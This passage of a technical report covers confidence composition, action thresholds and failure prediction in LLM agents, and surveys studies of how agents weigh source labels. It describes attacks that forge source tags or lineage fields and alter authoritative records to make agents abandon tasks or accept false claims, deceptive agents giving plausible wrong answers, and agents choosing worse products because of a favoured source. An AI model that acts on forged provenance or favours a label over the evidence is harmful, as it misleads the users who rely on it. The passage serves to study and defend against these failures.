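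Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, use a discount that can produce either answer, or one in between. They convert each score to log-odds, $\ell = \log\frac{c}{1-c}$, and multiply the sum by a number $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$c_{\text{combined}} = \sigma\bigl(w(\ell_1+\ell_2)\bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ converts log-odds back to a probability. If the agents disagree, the system takes the more confident agent's answer and uses the difference between the log-odds instead of the sum.

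| $w$ | Both agents at 80%, same answer | Agents at 80% and 60%, different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 94% | 73% |
| 0.65 | 86% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 62% |

Elahi and colleagues fitted $w$ to graded answers from 30 pairings of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The agents debated for one round, and each kept its original answer unless the debate had raised its confidence by more than a fitted amount. Across two versions of the method and two kinds of confidence score, the best $w$ was below 1 in 118 of 120 cases, with a median of 0.65. In the main version, the discount lowered ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 with token probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. It did not change the final answers and barely changed their ranking by confidence.

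These fitted values suggest that the agents shared many errors, but $w$ would also fall below 1 if the combined score were overconfident for any other reason. A single $w$ for all questions applies the same discount whether both agents repeated the same misconception or solved the question separately. A system with source records could apply a stronger discount when two agents cite the same page, although Elahi and colleagues did not test this.

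They also compared their method with a version of Lin and Hooi's debate. The table shows the change in F1, a measure similar to accuracy, relative to the better of the two models answering alone. All rows with confidence use stated confidence.

| | Yes-no questions | Stance, first set | Stance, second set | Hate speech | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate without confidence | −4.82 | −6.02 | −8.20 | −3.25 | +4.37 |
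| Debate with confidence shown to the agents | −5.31 | −6.16 | −7.25 | −2.77 | +4.41 |
| Debate with scores combined by software | +0.50 | −0.57 | −0.92 | +3.40 | +3.44 |

Showing the agents each other's confidence changed the result by less than one point on every task. Debate hurt most on tasks where the right label is open to interpretation, such as judging an author's stance. On those tasks, agents still talked each other out of right answers when they could see the confidence scores. Most of these losses disappeared when software combined the scores.

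This is less encouraging than Lin and Hooi's own results. Their models were mostly larger, and their debates were longer and used different questions, so each result may hold for its own setup. Still, applying fitted weights to two scores in software seems safer than asking the agents to take the scores into account. Fitting the weights requires graded answers from similar questions, which a developer may not have.

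### Programs that act above a threshold

Many programs use a simpler rule, such as "issue the refund if confidence is above 0.9". Suppose a correct action gains $b$, a wrong one costs $c$, and not acting gains and costs nothing. As with penalties for wrong answers on a test, described earlier, acting is worthwhile only if the probability $p$ of being correct is high enough:

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

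With $b = 1$ and $c = 9$, the threshold is 0.9. An action with a score of 0.95 seems to gain 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 on average. But if actions with that score are correct only 80% of the time, the true average is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1.0, so the program loses an average of 1 unit each time it acts on that score.

Errors of this size occur in practice. In Sánchez's test with financial documents, described earlier, every answer from GPT-5.6 Sol had a confidence of 90 or more, but a program that acted on all of them would lose about 0.71 per action with these payoffs. Acting on Fable 5's answers in that confidence range would gain 0.48 on average with only relevant documents, but lose 0.11 once Sánchez added irrelevant ones, because accuracy fell by six points while confidence hardly changed. Any true losses would be smaller, because the original grading was too strict.

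Not acting usually has a cost too. If the program can pass the case to a person at a cost of $d$, acting is better when

$$p > \frac{c-d}{b+c}.$$

With $d = 0.5$, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.85.

With enough graded cases, a developer can correct for inflated scores by measuring how often actions at each score are correct. Average accuracy above the cutoff isn't enough, because actions scored 0.99 that are nearly always correct can hide losses on actions scored 0.91.

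The rule also treats each action as a single decision, but an agent in the middle of a task can still ask a question, try again or undo a step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* therefore recommends estimating how much the outcome would improve if the agent stepped back now instead of continuing. Two agents may each have a 60% chance of finishing correctly, but if one is about to save a draft and the other is about to cancel a customer's flight, stopping to check helps far more in the second case.

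### Does confidence predict failure in long tasks?

Such decisions require a score that separates tasks that will succeed from those that will fail. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) tested whether scores can do this, using five models on four sets of tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated user and calls software tools. Three of the sets cover customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. The checks built into each set determined whether a task had succeeded.

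The table shows how well five kinds of score separated successes from failures. For kinds with several versions, it shows the result of whichever version did best for each model and task set. Choosing the version after seeing the results makes those figures somewhat too high.

| Kind of score | Extra work | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the agent's actions | None | 0.628 |
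| The model's own judgment of the task | One more request | 0.691 |
| Agreement on actions among repeated runs | Three more runs | 0.705 |
| Agreement among final messages | Three more runs and comparisons | 0.603 |
| Agreement on outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs and judgments | 0.686 |

Token probabilities were the least dependable. A task has many turns, so a developer has to decide how to combine their probabilities into one score. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telephone tasks, averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.73, but using only the first turn gave 0.23, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. Of the 240 combinations of scoring method, model and task set, 91 were below 0.5. A program that used one of those scores to decide which tasks to stop would tend to stop the ones that were going well.

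The other scores varied as well. Bouchard and Chauhan asked models whether the task had succeeded and used the probability of "True" as a confidence score. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.85 on general tool tasks but between 0.23 and 0.66 on the airline tasks, though the airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. Agreement among repeated runs was often a better score, but repetition is hard outside a test environment because an agent can't, for example, cancel a real booking four times to see whether the runs agree.

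All these scores also describe completed tasks. They could help a person decide which tasks to review, but Bouchard and Chauhan did not test whether acting on a score during a task prevents failures.

In one experiment in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. At every step, it stated the probability that its final answer would be right. The researchers compared these estimates with a formula that used only the step number, and with the product of the model's confidence in each step so far.

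| Estimate of final success | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.125 | 0.591 |
| Stated probability, recalibrated | 0.028 | 0.588 |
| Product of step confidences | 0.084 | 0.630 |
| Step number only | 0.046 | 0.562 |

Counting steps predicted failure almost as well as asking the model for its confidence. The raw stated probability was less well calibrated than the step count, but the comparison was uneven because the researchers had fitted only the step formula to graded outcomes. Once they also fitted a correction to the stated probability, it had the lowest calibration error in the table, though it still separated successes from failures poorly. Across all the experiments, which included four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the step count.

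The product of step confidences had the best AUROC here, but it can be wrong when the steps' errors are related, even if the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. In the survey's example, two steps depend on the same coin flip, so each has a confidence of 50% and the product is 25%. But the task succeeds 50% of the time if both steps need heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

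An average can also hide errors that matter when choosing a threshold. The stated probabilities were too high in the first and last quarters of a task and too low in the middle half. A threshold based on the average could therefore be too low near the end of a task, when irreversible actions such as payments often happen.

### Search tools and overconfidence

The tools an agent uses can change its confidence as well as its accuracy. Bouchard and Chauhan cite a 2026 study by Xuan and colleagues, which found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, made agents overconfident, while tools for verification, such as a program that runs code, could reduce miscalibration.

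A plausible explanation is that the two kinds of tool give different feedback. Code that fails produces an error message, which gives the agent a reason to lower its confidence. A search nearly always returns something, and a page on the right topic can look like support even if it doesn't contain the answer. Fable 5's results with irrelevant documents fit this explanation.

Search can raise an agent's accuracy and still make a confidence threshold less safe. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and states 75% confidence without search, but is right 80% of the time and states 95% confidence with it. A program that acts on answers with at least 90% stated confidence, and sends the rest to a person, would start acting on this agent's answers once it had search, and one in five of them would be wrong. A developer who gives an agent a new tool should therefore check its confidence against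 graded tasks again before keeping the old threshold.

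## Do AI agents judge a claim by its source label or by its content?

AI agents use both, and they often rely on the label when the content doesn't settle the choice. In most experiments that kept the text the same and changed only the named source, models changed their choices. Relying on the label can be sensible, because a source's reputation is evidence. It is an error when the label outweighs better evidence in the text, and a security problem when anyone can write the label.

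### Same facts, different labels

Suppose an agent reads two notes about the album *Wonderwall Music*. One dates it to November 1968 and cites a national library, while the other dates it to December and cites a social media account. A researcher can test whether the source label affects the agent's answer by swapping the two sources and asking again. If the agent picks the date attributed to the library both times, it is judging by the label. The researcher also has to show the notes in both orders, because models often choose an option based on its position.

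Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, ran a test of this kind on 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They used fictional people, buildings and organizations, so that no model could know the answers from training. Each of 7,440 pairs of tables disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. The sources were fictional too. The researchers measured how far the labels changed the probability that a model gave to answer A:

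$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{labels}) - P(A \mid \text{no labels}).$$

If a model gives claim A a 50% probability without source labels, and 60% when the labels attribute A to a government agency and claim B to a private person, the labels have raised A's probability by 10 percentage points.

All 13 models favored a fact with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven ranked government agencies and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. The count was still eleven when models could also answer that the question had no answer, an option most of them rarely took. Asking a model which source is more credible is a poor substitute for this test, because in 38 of 195 comparisons the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one in its choices.

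These preferences can be reasonable, because nothing in the tables favored either answer and a model that ignored the source labels could be discarding useful evidence. Suppose agencies are right about such facts 90% of the time and private individuals 70%, their errors are independent, and exactly one of the two answers is right. The previous section's rule for two conflicting scores then gives the agency about a 79% chance of being right.

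### Repetition can outweigh the source

A second copy of the same table from the same account adds no evidence, so it shouldn't change the answer. Schuster and colleagues tested this by setting one government table against social media accounts in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Which source models then favored |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 points | Social media |
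| Two copies of the table, from one account | 30.0 points | Social media |
| One table that named two accounts | 6.2 points | Government |

The first and third versions contain the same evidence, two accounts that agree, but their effects differ by almost 28 points. The first and second versions contain different evidence but have nearly the same effect. So the models were responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of sources.

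Instructing models to assess credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and combined this with a prompt about credibility. When a claim from a government source conflicted with an unsourced claim, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the preference for the government source fell only from 29.6 to 21.5. All these figures come from answers given without written reasoning, so models that reason first may behave differently.

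Some newer models detect when several pages repeat one source. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested 12 models on sets of web pages about fictional claims, all written in the same neutral style. Each set had two versions that differed only in two citation links, so that the pages depended on a single origin in one version and on two independent origins in the other. The table shows how many of 100 claims each of six models presented as established.

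| | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 |

Only the first three models changed their answers substantially. The others may still have read the links correctly. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 identified the shared origin in 91 of the 100 sets, yet it called the claim established in 89.

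### Familiar outlets, journals and shops

Real sources have reputations that models can learn in training. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models on pairs of items with the same meaning but different source names. For example, a model might be asked which of two equivalent news stories met higher journalistic standards. The larger models strongly preferred some sources and largely agreed with one another, while the smallest models had weak preferences.

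The preferences also depended on the subject. When models recommended papers for a seminar, they chose those labeled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time in health and medicine, but only 19% of the time in computer vision. The models seem to favor journals that publish in the relevant field, rather than a famous name in every field.

A more realistic test used coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. Models chose one of three articles per event, with the outlets' names hidden, shown or swapped. Most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, even when those outlets' names appeared on right-leaning articles. An auditor who looked only at the chosen articles could therefore conclude that a model prefers certain political views when it actually prefers certain outlets.

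Telling the models not to favor any outlet did little to reduce their preference, and sometimes strengthened it. But instructions worked well in another experiment by Khan and colleagues, in which models chose among Amazon sellers. When told to prioritize price, GPT-4.1-Nano picked the cheapest seller 70% of the time, up from 48.4%. Instructions to apply a criterion may work better than instructions to ignore one.

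The news experiment shows that labels influence choices, but not that the choices were wrong. An outlet's reputation is relevant to a question about journalistic standards, because one article reveals little about whether the outlet checks facts or corrects mistakes.

### When a worse match wins

Errors are easier to identify when users list exactly what they want. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agent models on 4,822 requests for products, accommodation and scholarly papers. The agents searched the live web and selected from up to ten results at a time. A separate model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The researchers then compared results that met the same requirements, rotating the list so that each appeared in every position.

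All 12 models favored some websites and avoided others in all three domains. For example, all 12 favored Walmart and 10 favored Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia.

The researchers next compared pairs in which one result met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the agent selected exactly one of the two. Agents selected the worse match 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better match came from a dispreferred one, 2% of the time when the sources were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sources were neutral. These figures are medians across models and domains.

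The 68% probably overstates how often users would be worse off. Among the 20 most common shopping sources, the ones most models avoided were YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Instagram and Yahoo. A video can mention a suitable pair of shoes without offering them for sale, so an agent has good reason to skip it even if its text meets every listed requirement.

Song and colleagues swapped the sources of two equally good results, leaving the titles and descriptions unchanged. In every domain, every model selected the same text more often when it carried a preferred source. The difference was 19 to 65 percentage points for products, 9 to 21 for papers and 3 to 24 for accommodation. The label therefore affects selection by itself, although an agent could still reasonably prefer a shop's address to a video site's.

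Missing information explains part of the effect. When a request set a price limit and the description gave no price, some agents reasoned that a preferred shop was usually cheap. The researchers added the same acceptable price to both products and measured how often agents chose the one from the preferred source:

| | No price shown | Same price shown |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |
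| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |

The price made a large difference for the two smallest open models but little for Qwen3.5-27B. Telling the models that the web address had no relation to price changed the rates by at most 1.3 points. Telling them that the shop they avoided was usually cheap lowered the rates by 7 to 23 points, but this only replaces one assumption with another, and the developer has to know which shop the model avoids.

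Training can create such preferences where none existed. Song and colleagues trained three models to choose the better of two products labelled with made-up shop names. When one name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop in 70% to 75% of cases where both products were equally good. When the name appeared on the better product half the time, they had no preference. Training with this even split also nearly eliminated an existing preference for Amazon.

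### When is the label good evidence?

Agents have the most reason to use source labels when they can't check the content. The agents in Song and colleagues' study saw only a title, a short extract and a web address, and couldn't open any page. With so little information, it is reasonable to guess a missing price from the shop's reputation. The guess should lose its influence once the price is visible, but in Qwen3.5-27B it mostly didn't.

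A label should matter least when the text contains everything needed for the judgment. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 505 people and three models evaluated comments containing logical fallacies, with labels such as "human" or "AI" or no label. The labels influenced people more than they influenced GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose judgments stayed comparatively stable. But these labels identified only who or what wrote the comment, which is a weaker cue than the name of a respected institution.

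Source labels can change other models' judgments even when the content stays the same. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), open models compared two summaries written by the same language model. Labeling one as written by a language model and the other as produced by an older method, without changing either summary, shifted 29% to 51% of judgments toward the favored label, depending on the model.

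A source label can also make a model more likely to give up a correct answer for a false one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected questions that models had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then added misleading text attributed to sources ranging from friends to academic papers. Accuracy fell more when the source was more authoritative. Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to about 85% on facts where it also did well on the surrounding subject, and to about 75% where it didn't. Agreement among repeated answers, a standard confidence score, had been perfect for all these questions, so it could not show which answers were likely to change.

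### Learning reliability from past answers

An agent can instead judge its sources by their record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, studied agents that see other agents' answers to a question before giving their own. They first tested whether ordinary training teaches a model to use these agents' past accuracy. One agent had been right in all five previous rounds and another had always been wrong, but the two switched roles on the final question. A model that relied on their records should have followed the agent that was now wrong. With the agents' reasoning visible, the reversal lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on mathematics problems only from 86.5% to 81.1%, so the model had mostly ignored the records.

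Their method splits the task in two to make the model use the history. In the first stage, the model sees only the earlier questions and answers, writes a short profile of each agent, and names the most reliable one. In the second, it receives these profiles with the new question and the agents' new answers. Because the first stage hides the new answers, persuasive arguments in them can't influence the profiles. Small models also received a training reward for naming the right agent.

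The method helped most when other agents were deceptive. In one test, one agent was always right and three others gave plausible wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash answered 87.8% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly when it saw the other agents' reasoning but not their history, and 98.9% with the two-stage method. When the other agents were ordinary models trying to answer correctly, its accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 85.6%, a gain of two correct answers out of 90 questions.

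The deception test also made reliability unusually easy to learn, because each agent was right either always or never. In practice, five rounds give little evidence of how reliable a source is. A source that is right 70% of the time will get all five right about 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

Relying on a source's record can mislead an agent when the source changes. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the agents' roles, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash using their method fell by more than 40%. They warn that a reliable agent may later fail or come under an attacker's control. A system should therefore keep updating its profiles and still check important claims from sources with good records.

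### What this means for unsigned lineage records

A receiving agent can depend even more on the label than the agents in these experiments did, because it may see the lineage record without the sources. Jiao and colleagues tested this with four OpenAI models that received a short briefing and a field describing how well sourced the claim was. When the field was correct, the models accepted all 384 well-sourced claims and none of the 400 weakly sourced ones. The researchers then deliberately chose a weak model to fill in the field. When that model wrongly described the sources as independent, the receiving models accepted the claim in 159 of 164 cases.

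So a lineage field can control what a receiving agent does, whoever wrote it. In an unsigned record, any agent or web page that can write to the field can claim a respected source. Let $r$ be the chance that a claim from the named source is true, $g$ the chance that the label is genuine, and $f$ the chance that a claim with a forged label is true. The chance that the claim is true is then

$$g\,r + (1-g)\,f.$$

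Suppose claims with genuine labels are correct 95% of the time ($r = 0.95$) and claims with forged labels are correct 20% of the time ($f = 0.2$). A label that is certainly genuine then supports 95% confidence in the claim, but a label with a 20% chance of being forged supports only 80%. Forgers will also tend to choose the names that agents trust most, so the probability that a label is genuine ($g$) may be lowest for the best-regarded sources.

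Khan and colleagues found that models tend to treat different forms of a source's name alike if they look similar. The researchers think this could make impersonation easier, since a forger may not need the exact name. Models can also choose a source less often when its name appears in a genuine but unfamiliar form. GPT-4.1-Nano chose Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time under its full name, and 53% under its real account name on X.

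A cryptographic signature, like those in the C2PA records described earlier, would let software check who made the record. Track records also require reliable identities, because without them an impostor can take credit for another agent's good history. The same applies to Raja's grades for everyone who passes a claim on.

Where signatures aren't available, agents need a record outside the message to check it against. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), forged source tags on a false warning barely changed how often three agents abandoned a task. In the logs, agents checked the warning against an authoritative record, but they nearly always abandoned the task when the attacker had altered that record.

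Developers can also make agents less dependent on the source label. As in the claim record described earlier, the search tool can fill in the source field, and the record can include the supporting passage. The record can also give the number of independent origins, a field that Jiao and colleagues added to theirs. A checking model can then compare the claim with the passage while the source's name is hidden, and software can factor in the source's reputation afterward. This separation worked for Zhou and colleagues, but none of these studies tested it on lineage records.
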